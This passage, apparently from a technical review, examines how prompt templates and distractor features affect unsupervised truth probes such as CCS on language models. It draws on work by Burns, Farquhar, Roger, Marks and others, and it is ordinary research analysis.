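In one experiment they did train on a single template per dataset, to see how many examples CCS needs. They tested the resulting probe on all of the dataset's templates, and it often did well after training on few examples. However, they had picked the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which requires labels and favours wordings that already prompt the model to judge the text correctly. We can infer little from this about how well a probe would do if trained on the first template its author thought of.

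### Noise, chance and the choice of sign

Some of any spread is sampling noise. Burns and colleagues test on 400 examples per dataset (200 for COPA) and use the same examples under every template. Suppose that a probe is equally good under all templates in the long run, but that any two templates lead to different answers on a share d of the examples. With n examples, the limited size of the test set alone produces a spread of about

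√(d / 2n)

If d is 20% and n is 400, this comes to 1.6 points. Noise and real differences combine so that their squares add, so removing the noise lowers calibrated zero-shot only from 6.1 to 5.9, but lowers CCS on GPT-J from 2.5 to 1.9. The true share d is unknown, but noise inflates the smallest values in the table most, so the probes' real advantage may be a little larger than it looks.

On the other hand, a low spread can hide a lot of disagreement. Take a probe that is right on 62% of examples under each of two templates, roughly the average for CCS on GPT-J, and suppose that its errors under the two are unrelated. The templates then lead to opposite answers on

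2 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 47%

of the examples. The two accuracies are the same and the spread is zero, yet the wording decides nearly half of the answers. This is an extreme case, because the errors under two templates are usually related (hard examples tend to be hard in any wording). But the spread would look just as good if it were true.

Low accuracy can produce a low spread, because a probe that has learned nothing useful gets about 50% under every template. GPT-J has both the lowest CCS accuracy and the lowest spread, so its 2.5 should not be taken as a sign of a good probe. But low accuracy can't fully explain the low spread. UnifiedQA has almost the same spread at 82% accuracy, and GPT-J's own outputs are even closer to chance than its probe but vary twice as much.

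The sign choice is another reason for caution. A probe that guesses at random on 400 balanced examples gets 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Keeping the better of the two signs turns 47% into 53% and leaves 53% unchanged. The average rises to 50 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 52%, and the standard deviation shrinks to 1.5 points because no result is now below 50%. Zero-shot answers are not flipped in this way, so a template that leads the model to the wrong answer more often than the right one keeps its accuracy below 50% and adds to the spread.

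The measured spread can depend on whether researchers choose the probe's sign once per dataset or separately for each template. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time on eight templates and 15% of the time on a ninth, whose wording reverses the meaning of the probe's output. With a separate sign for each template, all nine accuracies are 85% and the spread is zero. With one sign for the dataset, the average drops to 77% and the spread exceeds 20 points. Burns and colleagues write that they choose the sign for "a given test set", which could mean either. The low spreads in the table are good evidence that such reversals were rare only if they chose it per dataset, because choosing it per template would have hidden any reversals.

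### The misleading prefix

The templates for the ten datasets were all written to ask the question without misleading the model. Burns and colleagues also tried text meant to confuse it, the string of absurd answers mentioned earlier. The answers include claims that people in the United States live for 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate text would continue in the same style and give wrong answers, while its activations would still contain the right ones.

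Only UnifiedQA showed this pattern strongly. With the prefix, its outputs lost 9.5 points of accuracy, while CCS gained 1.7. The principal-component method lost 2.1 points, and the supervised probe stayed about the same. The spread in accuracy across templates barely changed for any of these methods, so the prefix did not make the probes noticeably more sensitive to the rest of the wording.

With the prefix, average calibrated zero-shot accuracy over the five models other than T0 fell from 67.2% to 65.4%, while CCS stayed at 71.2%. This doesn't show a general advantage for the probe, because UnifiedQA accounts for the whole fall, and the gains and losses of the other four models roughly cancel out. On DeBERTa, the prefix reduced CCS accuracy from 78.5% to 75.4% and raised its spread from 3.8 to 5.2, while the accuracy of the model's outputs fell by less than one point.

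Even for UnifiedQA, it is doubtful that the outputs became false because the model imitated false text, since correct answers in the prefix had much the same effect. Burns and colleagues found that without the prefix, the model's most likely answers to the IMDB questions were "positive" and "negative". With it, many of the top candidates were irrelevant, including a good number of numerals, apparently because several answers in the prefix are numbers. They see this as some evidence of imitation, but a model that is about to answer a question about a film review with a number is confused about the task, which is different from representing the correct answer internally and outputting the opposite one.

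The robust CCS probe was applied to UnifiedQA's encoder. When applied to the decoder, which is closer to the output, CCS lost nearly as much accuracy as the model's outputs did. This suggests that a prefix can disturb the later processing of a question while leaving the early processing largely intact.

Burns and colleagues say the setting is the same as in their main results, so they apparently trained the probes on texts that included the prefix. A probe could then adapt to the prefix, and normalisation would remove whatever the prefix adds to every text. Later experiments used a harder test, training on ordinary prompts and testing on misleading ones. The misleading prompts were also more direct, such as asking for the incorrect answer or mentioning one of the answers beforehand. They reduced the accuracy of most models' outputs far more than the original prefix had. CCS usually lost accuracy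 too, but less, and UnifiedQA was again the least affected.

### Three templates on TruthfulQA

Farquhar and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that ordinary wording can matter a great deal. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022. Each item shows a question with a proposed answer, randomly true or false, and asks whether the answer is true. One prompt in the contrast pair ends in "true" and the other in "false".

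They compared three templates:

- The default template contains only the question, the proposed answer and the request for a verdict.
- The literal template first gives an instruction to interpret each question literally, to research it carefully without falling for myths, and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.
- The professor template gives the same instruction but presents it as one that a Professor Smith received.

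The instruction comes from the creators of TruthfulQA, who had found that it improved the answers models generate, and it was not written to mislead probes.

The unsupervised probes did poorly on Chinchilla with the default template. Both longer templates raised their accuracy, most clearly for the principal-component method and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues show the accuracies in charts without giving exact figures. Plots of the activations are consistent with this result: true and false items overlap under the default template and separate somewhat better under the other two. The improvement does not depend on introducing a character, because the literal template also raises accuracy and does not mention a professor.

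Unlike the table at the start of this section, this experiment trains and tests a separate probe for each template, so it measures the risk that a researcher with only one template faces. It also reports results from 50 random starting points per method, whereas Burns and colleagues keep only the run with the lowest loss out of ten. TruthfulQA questions are much harder than deciding whether a film review is positive. They have a tempting wrong answer, and a model trained on a lot of human text may well represent both what is true and what people commonly say. The low spreads on sentiment and topic datasets may not carry over to such questions.

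Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the probes detected truth, an instruction to read questions literally would make no difference. A reasonable reply is that the default template may not have prompted Chinchilla to judge the truth of the answers, which CCS requires. The instruction also nearly states TruthfulQA's grading standard, which is literal truth about the real world. A question about a superstition has one answer within the superstition and another outside it, and the default template does not specify which one counts. On this view, the probe found truth whenever the template made the question clear.

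The reply explains the result but doesn't help anyone choose a template. Researchers can only find out that the default is the bad one by comparing accuracies, which requires correct labels, and an unsupervised probe is meant to work without them. A researcher could have reasoned correctly in advance that clear instructions are better. But the instruction also tells the model to say "I have no comment" when in doubt, an answer that neither half of the pair contains, so a researcher could just as well have predicted that it would lower the probe's accuracy.

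A high supervised ceiling would show that Chinchilla's activations still contained the truth under the default template and that the unsupervised probes missed it. Farquhar and colleagues say that logistic regression worked well in all their experiments, but they report its accuracy on its own training data. Because the activations have many more dimensions than TruthfulQA has questions, logistic regression can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones. We therefore can't tell whether the default template made the truth harder for the probe to find or kept the model from working it out.

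The effect is also less clear on other models. On T5, most accuracies were near chance under all three templates, so the wording made little difference. On T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, k-means did clearly better with the professor template, but the differences were otherwise less systematic. The experiment shows convincingly that a natural change of wording can decide whether an unsupervised probe works, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

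The main text and the appendix print slightly different versions of the templates, which makes the experiment harder to repeat exactly. The label follows "The answer is" in one version and comes directly after the question in the other. Only one version of the professor template ends by announcing the professor's responses. These differences may matter because the experiment tests the effect of template wording.

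### What a stable accuracy leaves open

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reanalyzes CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, focusing on what can be inferred about a probe from its accuracy. Roger kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so that missing information could not explain a poor result.

On these datasets, probes with random weights were already highly accurate, although CCS did better. A difference in CCS accuracy between templates may therefore have little to do with what CCS learned. Suppose CCS gets 85% with one template and 75% with another, while random probes get 78% and 65%. Most of the 10-point gap then exists because the first template makes truth a larger part of the difference between the two halves of each pair, so almost any direction picks it up.

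Roger also tested whether CCS finds the only direction that separates true from false. After training one probe, he trained a second whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on up to twenty. Accuracy fell only slightly. For a UnifiedQA probe trained on all datasets, it went from 92% to 91% at the second step. Since perpendicular probes can be almost equally accurate, getting 80% with each of two templates does not show that the two probes found the same direction.

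However, each of the twenty directions seems to pick up part of the same difference between the average false text and the average true text, so they are probably not separate representations of truth. When Roger removed the single direction between those two averages from the data, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50%. A commenter on the analysis pointed out that artificial data with no language model behind it can behave the same way, so the result may reflect linear algebra more than how models represent truth.

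When two templates lead CCS to very different directions, the wording is a more likely cause than the random starting point, at least on datasets where repeated runs agree. Ten runs on one such dataset gave fairly similar directions. Roger measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. He considers 0.4 already large, which is reasonable because two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

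The CCS loss, which is low when a probe is consistent and confident, is a weak guide for choosing a template without labels. In Roger's results, the loss on new examples was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe gets by outputting 0.4 for everything. Probes with a loss this high often classify both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. They still tend to give the right answer, because they are usually more confident about the half they get right, so the average of the two estimates falls on the correct side of 0.5. An accurate probe can therefore have a poor loss. A good loss also doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because a probe for any other property of the text can have one.

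### GPT-J and the models that came after it

Almost all current language models are autoregressive, meaning they process text from left to right and predict the next token. GPT-J is the only autoregressive model in the table, and CCS is less accurate on it than on any other model there.

The accuracy of CCS on GPT-J's last layer depends heavily on the last few tokens of the template. Roger found this by adding a distracting suffix after the answer, so that the final token no longer decided whether the text was true. CCS did much better in earlier layers. He tentatively suggests that the last layer of an autoregressive model mainly holds what the model needs to predict the next token, and the truth of the whole text may matter little for predicting what follows the word "positive". This doesn't explain everything, because logistic regression still worked well on the last layer with the suffix,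 and Roger says he doesn't know why.

This casts doubt on GPT-J's results in the table. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* records a stray end-of-text token in the version of the code that Roger identifies as the one used for the original experiments. If the error was present when Burns and colleagues ran GPT-J, its figures are for a slightly different template from the one in their appendix, and the templates differ at the point where GPT-J is most sensitive.

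In a workshop study, Bashkansky and colleagues improved CCS's poor performance on autoregressive models, following earlier work by Belrose and Mallen. They also examined the effect of putting several examples before the question, which changes the template. As a baseline, they added predictions read from the model's intermediate layers. If these predictions are as accurate as the probe, then the probe's advantage over the final output comes mainly from reading an earlier layer rather than from CCS.

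Canavan and colleagues studied more recent models, the autoregressive Llama 3.1 family. Their main results do not report how much accuracy varies across different wordings of the same question, so they do not update the table. But in one of their tests, the template should have made a difference and mostly didn't. The test used LIAR, a dataset of political claims, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. One version of the prompt asks about the leaning, and another asks whether the claim is correct.

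When the prompt asked about political leaning, all the methods gave answers that matched it. When the prompt asked about correctness, every method except those that combined many principal-component probes still gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. The methods that failed included CCS, the ordinary principal-component method and the model's own zero-shot answers. A probe that fails this way would score very well on Burns and colleagues' measure of template sensitivity, because its predictions barely change even when the prompt asks a different question.

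## When the wording leads the probe to a feature other than truth

Unsupervised probes tend to detect whatever varies most between the two halves of the pairs. If a property of the text other than truth (a distractor feature) affects the activations more strongly than truth does, the probe will usually detect that property instead. A change of wording can therefore change the probe's predictions even when the question stays the same.

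### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Farquhar and colleagues use two theorems about yes-or-no properties of questions to prove that a low CCS loss is not evidence of truth. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 otherwise. For film reviews, the property could be that the review names an actor, or that a coin tossed for that review came up heads.

**Theorem 1.** For every such property there is a probe with a CCS loss of zero whose predictions match the property exactly.

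To prove this, take the probe with p(x+) = h(q) and p(x-) = 1 − h(q). Its losses on any pair are

consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The second line holds because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always zero. The prediction is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x-), which is [h(q) + h(q)] / 2 = h(q).

The proof does not rely on any property of truth. The probe only has to distinguish x+ from x-, which the label word makes easy, and assign them opposite values. The loss is the same whichever of the two is assigned 1.

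A real CCS probe ends in a sigmoid, whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so its loss can approach zero but never reach it. A small positive loss still does not distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks another property. By Theorem 2, for any probe and any yes-or-no property, there is a second probe that has the same loss and whose predictions match the property.

The second probe replaces both of the first probe's probabilities p with 1 − p on every question where the first probe's prediction disagrees with the property. This leaves the symmetric loss unchanged, but it would change the original confidence loss, so the theorem needs the symmetric version. The same replacement, applied to all questions at once, is what makes the sign choice necessary, but here it can be applied to any subset of them. A training set of 600 questions allows 2⁶⁰⁰ different sets of answers,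 and for each of them some probe has the same loss as the first probe.

Both theorems concern probes that can be any function of the text, so they do not show that a linear probe can express a given property or that training would find it. When the activations have more dimensions than there are texts, linearity barely restricts what the probe can fit on the training questions. But the pattern will continue on new questions only if the probe's direction matches something the model represents, which rules out a coin toss that leaves no trace in the text.

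The theorems therefore don't predict what a probe will find in practice. Farquhar and colleagues say the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the model may influence this, but they see no robust argument that any of them leads the probe to truth.

### A random word after the answer

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla and IMDB reviews. The original template ends "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", followed by the label word. The modified version adds a full stop and one more word, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both texts in a pair get the same extra word. The researchers scored each probe twice, once against the sentiment of the review and once against the inserted word.

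All the unsupervised methods predicted sentiment well with the ordinary template, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%) when the extra word was inserted. The principal-component method and k-means instead predicted the inserted word with high accuracy. The CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting points, split into two groups, and many of them predicted the inserted word with 100% accuracy.

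The model's activations still encoded sentiment. A plot of the activations along their three main directions of variation shows a clear grouping by inserted word and, within each group, a weaker grouping by sentiment. The unsupervised methods detected the stronger grouping, by inserted word.

The test is artificial, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, since no real dataset has texts that end in "Banana" or "Shed". It is also close to a worst case, because they read the activation at the last token, which belongs to the inserted word. But it shows that ordinary training can produce a linear probe that detects a property unrelated to the question, a possibility the theorems leave open.

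Results on other datasets and models varied:

- On BoolQ, the yes-no questions about a passage, Chinchilla gave roughly the same pattern, although accuracy was modest even without the extra word.
- On DBpedia, the correct topic remained the strongest feature in Chinchilla's activations and the inserted word came second. The principal-component method and k-means stayed accurate, while CCS found the topic in some runs and the word in others.
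- T5 behaved like Chinchilla on IMDB and BoolQ, with lower accuracies.
- T5-FLAN-XXL, the version of T5 with instruction training, was more resistant, but some CCS runs still found the inserted word.

The same insertion had a different outcome on DBpedia. Whether a probe picks up the distractor instead of the right answer seems to depend on their relative strength, which differs between datasets and models.

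### How the inserted word survives normalisation

The result is puzzling at first because "banana" appears in both halves of a pair. A probe that detected only this word would give both halves the same probability, and its consistency loss would be as high as 1. The principal-component method subtracts one half from the other, which should cancel the word. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) describes how he raised doubts about the experiment in an online discussion and how Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who worked on it, answered them.

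Shah's explanation is that the probe uses a combination of the inserted word and the label word. In the table, +1 stands for "Banana" in the third column and for "positive" in the fourth. The last column is the product of those two columns.

| Inserted word | Half of the pair | Inserted word alone | Label word alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | x+ ("positive") | +1 | +1 | +1 |
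| Banana | x- ("negative") | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shed | x+ ("positive") | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | x- ("negative") | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The label word has the value +1 in every x+ text, so subtracting the average over these texts removes it. The combination of label word and inserted word is +1 in half of the x+ texts and −1 in the other half, so its average is zero and normalisation leaves it unchanged. It also has opposite signs in the two texts of each pair, as CCS requires. A probe that follows this combination scores x+ high when the text ends in "Banana" and low when it ends in "Shed", so its final predictions sort the reviews by inserted word.

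Truth has the same structure. If we replace "Banana" and "Shed" with positive and negative reviews, the last column becomes +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Normalisation therefore cannot remove every combination of this kind without also removing truth. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) propose clustering the activations first and then normalising each cluster separately.

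A linear probe can add the columns for the inserted word and the label word, but the sums are +2, 0, 0 and −2, and no threshold separates the first and last rows from the middle two. The probe can use the combination only if the model's activations contain a separate direction for it. This combination is, up to its sign, the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the two properties. Marks also doubted that such a direction would exist, because it is hard to see why a model would compute the XOR of "ends in Banana" and "contains the answer positive". Shah suggested that a model with both properties and their XOR available can read off any yes-or-no function of the two in later layers. Marks found the claim very implausible, ran experiments to refute it, and concluded that Shah was right.

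He used Llama-2-13B and statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the others, and trained supervised probes on the activation at the final full stop. Linear probes identified the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains a negation" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. He then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without negation, much as CCS does with the two label words. After that, no linear probe could detect the negation, but linear probes could still detect the XOR.

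This makes Shah's explanation plausible but doesn't fully confirm it, because Marks used labels, and a supervised probe can find a direction that is far too faint for an unsupervised one. In a preliminary result from a similar test with product reviews on a different model, another participant got over 90% on each of the two properties but at most 75% on their XOR. Marks also found that a truth probe trained only on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, which should not have happened if the XOR of truth and the name had been as strong as truth itself.

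One suggestion in the discussion was that these combinations arise incidentally. A model may represent one property slightly differently when the other is present, and with thousands of dimensions, a probe can detect even a small difference if it is systematic. Shah also expects most such combinations to be weak. If so, a random word will usually be harmless, and it is unclear why this one outweighed the sentiment of the review in Chinchilla. A plausible reason is that it was at the last token.

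### An opinion stated in the template

The second experiment inserts a character's opinion, which could occur in real text. The template introduces Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." Either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, follows the review. The text ends with "What do you think? I think it is" and the label word.

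On Chinchilla and IMDB, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups. The activations formed two main clusters by Alice's opinion, each subdivided by sentiment. These results are from layer 30 of 80, and the probes also predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment at the other layers that Farquhar and colleagues tried.

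Farquhar and colleagues then varied how often the template gives Alice's opinion, from zero to seven times, with additions such as "She says it's clearly positive." A single mention was enough to make the probe follow her opinion on Chinchilla and T5. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more, and they used five when comparing datasets. Even then, CCS on this model followed Alice in only some runs. They suspect that instruction training made the model more robust. The comparison with T5 is fairly clean, because T5-FLAN-XXL is a further-trained T5, but it involves only one pair of models, and with enough repetition the opinion affected the probe on T5-FLAN-XXL too.

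The experiment shows that the probe no longer tracked the review, but it is less certain what it tracked instead. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may not represent Alice's opinion. Her opinion and the answer slot each contain the word "positive" or "negative", so the probe could simply detect whether the two words match. This is the same combination as in the table, with Alice's word in place of "Banana". Both explanations predict the same result on every item, so accuracy cannot distinguish between them.

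The matching-word reading also makes this result easier to explain than the one with "Banana". Knowing whether a word repeats an earlier one helps predict text, which is an ordinary reason for a model to represent it. The choice of reading doesn't matter to someone who only wants to classify reviews, because the probe is useless either way. But this experiment alone cannot establish the broader claim that unsupervised probes mix up a model's knowledge with the beliefs of characters in the text, because the probe may only be detecting matching words.

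Arguably, the probe still found a kind of truth. The completed text ends in "I think it is positive", and in the template, everyone copies Alice, so the speaker's statement is true when it agrees with her, whatever the review expresses. But on this reading, an apparently small addition to the template changed the question from what the review expresses to what the speaker would say, and the researcher could not detect the change from the loss.

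### An opinion the template only implies

In the third experiment, the prompt has no word indicating Alice's opinion on the item that the probe classifies. The task is to choose between two topics for a DBpedia text. The template shows three solved examples and then the new text, followed by "Alice says" and "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". In the default version, Alice answers all three examples correctly. In the modified version, she gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company, and the examples describe her as an anti-capitalist who wants to avoid saying "Company".

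These instructions are the same for every item. Predicting Alice's answer requires working out whether the new text is about a company and reversing the answer if it is. Farquhar and colleagues used a dataset in which half the texts were about companies and half about the other thirteen topics. They chose the probe's sign using only the other topics, so a probe that followed Alice would be marked wrong on the company texts.

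On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's answer for companies while doing relatively well on all other topics. The rest gave the correct topic throughout. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss would not reliably help, because Theorem 2 gives no reason to expect that run to ignore Alice.

The principal-component method and k-means remained accurate on companies. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the modified template still affected both methods, because under it the activations formed four clusters, which a method could have split by topic choice or by Alice's opinion. This is weaker evidence than a wrong prediction, because it shows only that the methods could have failed.

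The effect did not appear with the other models. With T5-FLAN-XXL, CCS was accurate under both templates. With T5, CCS was about 60% accurate on the other topics and much more accurate on companies, whether or not Alice was an anti-capitalist. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the probe had mostly learned to recognise companies. Here the distractor came from the dataset, half of which was about companies, and not from Alice.

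The Chinchilla result is better evidence than the second experiment that a probe can follow a character's answer, because matching label words cannot explain it. But the prompt is again about what the character says. "Alice says 'Choice 2'" is literally true if Alice would say that, so the runs that predicted her answer were arguably correct. The difference between runs is harder to dismiss, because with the same template, model and data, the random starting point determined whether the probe predicted the topic or Alice's answer.

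### Whose knowledge a probe could find

One reader objected in the online discussion that Chinchilla was a poor choice of model because it was trained only to predict human text. On this view, it contains only simulations of human writers and has no knowledge of its own that a probe could miss. One of the researchers replied that they had chosen Chinchilla for technical and organisational reasons. He agreed that the lack of models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation, but still expected such models to represent the beliefs of other characters.

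Another participant disputed the premise. If children in a story go to the kitchen for cookies that their father has already eaten, predicting what they find requires keeping track of what happened to the cookies, separately from what the children believe. A model trained only on text may therefore still benefit from a distinct representation of what is real. If it has one, that representation is what a truth probe should find, and a probe that tracks a character's beliefs has found a different feature.

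Burns had proposed that a model may have only a few features that behave consistently like truth, in which case one could list them all, distractors included, and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because predicting text from the internet requires representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs would satisfy much the same consistency conditions. They expect future methods with stricter conditions to avoid distractors like "Banana" but to remain vulnerable to simulated beliefs.

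The researchers have little direct evidence for this prediction. They also tried a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping CCS would discover those beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Most of the researchers still considered their hypothesis 90% to 95% likely, though less likely than before the experiment.

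### Distractors in more recent tests

Canavan and colleagues repeated the question in 2026 with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and a wider range of methods. Besides CCS and the principal-component method, they tested:

- prompting without solved examples, and with examples whose labels were random or came from the model's own earlier answers;
- a supervised probe trained on an easy dataset, in the hope that it would carry over to the harder task;
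- a probe trained with both the CCS loss on the hard task and correct labels on the easy one;
- ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, weighted by their agreement with one another or by their performance on the easy dataset.

Each example in the first dataset contains a school maths problem, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution is more correct than the second. It also includes one of three distractors, each unrelated to which solution is right. Two other datasets have their own competing properties.

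| Dataset | Intended property | Distractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | Which solution is correct | A professor's stated answer | Most methods lose more than 10 points of accuracy |
| Maths solutions | Which solution is correct | Extra punctuation in one solution | Most stay within 5 points |
| Maths solutions | Which solution is correct | Past or future tense in one solution | Most stay within 2 points |
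| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All follow leaning more closely, except ensembles of principal components |
| Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All but one unsupervised or easy-to-hard method follow toxicity about as closely or more closely |

The prompt includes "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by a number that agrees with one of the two solutions at random. The label words are "True" and "False", so the probe cannot succeed by matching a label word, as it could with Alice, though it could still match the professor's number with the number in a solution. Accuracy on the intended question fell less than on Chinchilla, where it dropped to chance, but the fall shows that a more natural and less insistent opinion can still affect the probe.

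Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that the professor's opinion does more harm than tense or punctuation because it is more salient to the model. The model may instead be treating the opinion as evidence. None of the methods lets the model work through the problem in writing, and if it can't tell which solution is right, relying on the professor's opinion is reasonable. Even a perfect probe for what the model considers true would then lose accuracy, because the professor is wrong half the time. Prompting methods also got worse, which fits either explanation.

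LIAR and Civil Comments test whether naming the intended task in the prompt helps. On LIAR, as described earlier, most methods followed political leaning whichever property the prompt named. The result was similar on Civil Comments, where one template claims that a comment is toxic and another claims that it is sexually explicit. The methods found toxicity when the prompt named it, but they would probably have found it anyway. Naming explicitness was mostly not enough for them to find it.

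The failure on LIAR may be partly due to missing knowledge. A model can often guess a speaker's politics from a sentence, but it needs outside facts to judge whether the sentence is correct, and an 8-billion-parameter model will lack many of them. Civil Comments is a better test in this respect because a comment's sexual explicitness is visible in the comment itself. The longer TruthfulQA templates, by contrast, improved the probes on Chinchilla. Perhaps an instruction can strengthen the intended property, but not always enough for the probe to find it instead of a strong competing one.

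No method worked on both datasets. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues note in their summary that the ensembles of principal components avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR but did not solve the problem on Civil Comments. Only prompting with examples the model had labelled itself worked on Civil Comments, and it did not help on LIAR.

Distractors also appeared in datasets where nobody had deliberately added them. Unsupervised methods did poorly on the sequences of computer commands, even with equal numbers of harmless and malicious examples. Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as length. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B on a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions with no objectively correct answer. CCS separated the maths from the politics. Prompting with self-labelled examples classified the maths well, but it also classified all the politically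 liberal answers as correct.

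## How the template changes the truth direction in the activations

An unsupervised probe can give different results under two templates because training may have picked out a different feature, as happened with the random words and stated opinions described above, or because the model may represent truth differently under the two wordings. In the second case, even a method that detected only truth would produce two different probes.

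Supervised probes help to separate these causes because they are trained to predict truth labels. If supervised probes trained on the same statements under two templates have different directions, an unrelated distractor is an unlikely explanation. It is still possible, since a supervised probe will use any property that correlates with the labels in its training data. Most of the evidence in this section comes from supervised probes, usually trained on single statements rather than contrast pairs.

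Applying an old probe to a new wording shows whether the old direction still works, while training a new probe on that wording shows whether the activations still separate true from false at all. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the activations still separate true from false, but along a different direction.

### Comparing two directions

The comparisons below mostly use cosine similarity, the measure that Roger applied to repeated CCS runs. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

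cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

In a model with only two dimensions, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a dot product of 12 − 12 = 0, so they are perpendicular, or orthogonal.

Two probes can classify similarly even if their directions have a low cosine similarity. For example, the probe directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If the activations vary independently along the two axes, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the scores of both probes depend almost entirely on the first axis, and their correlation is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98.

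Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a version of cosine similarity that takes this into account. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for plain cosine similarity. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied along fewer than 100 of them, so most of what plain cosine similarity compares has no effect on any classification.

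The 98% is less surprising once the formula is written out, because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate closely with its scores must do well too. The comparison is still a good reason not to infer too much from a plain cosine near zero.

### A bare statement against a question

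The most direct test of how a template affects the truth direction is in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). They used two Llama and two Gemma models, all instruction-trained and with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, they trained a supervised linear probe on the last token's activation.

One template was the statement alone, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The other put "Is the following correct?" on the line before it and "Answer:" after it. The statements came from nine tasks:

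- Simple facts about which country a city is in, the same facts negated, and two such facts joined by "and".
- Three counting tasks, such as whether exactly two cities in a list are in Germany.
- Equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

For the simple facts, the negated facts and the pairs of facts, the probe trained on bare statements was almost orthogonal to the one trained with the question. For arithmetic and counting, the similarity between the two probes was also low in the early and middle layers but higher in the last ones.

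When the bare-statement probe was applied to the text with the question, AUROC for simple facts and their negations dropped sharply, but only at certain layers. At other layers, the probe still ranked the statements well, although it was nearly perpendicular to the one trained on the text with the question. On arithmetic, AUROC fell moderately. The largest drop was at layer 12 for one-operation equations, where the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 even on bare statements. On the counting tasks, AUROC fell a lot throughout, even though the two probes' directions were more alike in the last layers than they were for simple facts.

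So some directions with high cosine similarity transfer poorly here, while some with low similarity transfer well. The strength of the truth signal may explain this. At layer 25, the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance in the activations for simple facts and about 1% for the two harder counting tasks. When the share is that small, stronger features can outweigh the truth signal even if the probe is only slightly misaligned.

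Poulis and colleagues also tried three other instructions. One asks whether the statement is "TRUE or FALSE", another asks "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?", and the third adapts the second for arithmetic. Probes trained under any two of the instructions were highly similar, so rewording the instruction changed the truth direction much less than adding one did.

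An instruction can also make a probe start to work only at a later layer. This happened for some tasks, most strongly for the counting task with only two cities. Someone who compares two templates at one fixed layer could mistake this delay for a loss of the truth signal. An instruction sometimes also lowered the best AUROC that a probe reached at any layer.

### The instruction and the word "Answer"

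Besides the question, the two templates differ in their final token, whose activations the probe uses. It is a full stop in the bare statement and a colon in the longer text. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop, the truth direction for the longer text hardly changed, and it remained just as dissimilar to the direction for the bare statement.

Removing "Answer" altogether, which left "Is the following correct?" before the statement and nothing after it, again produced a truth direction closely aligned with that of the bare statement. The question alone is therefore not enough to shift the direction. The probe also has to read a token after the statement, where the model is about to respond.

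Two further controls kept the cue "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." Both moved the truth direction away from that of the bare statement in most layers, but less than the instructions did, so the cue doesn't fully explain the shift either.

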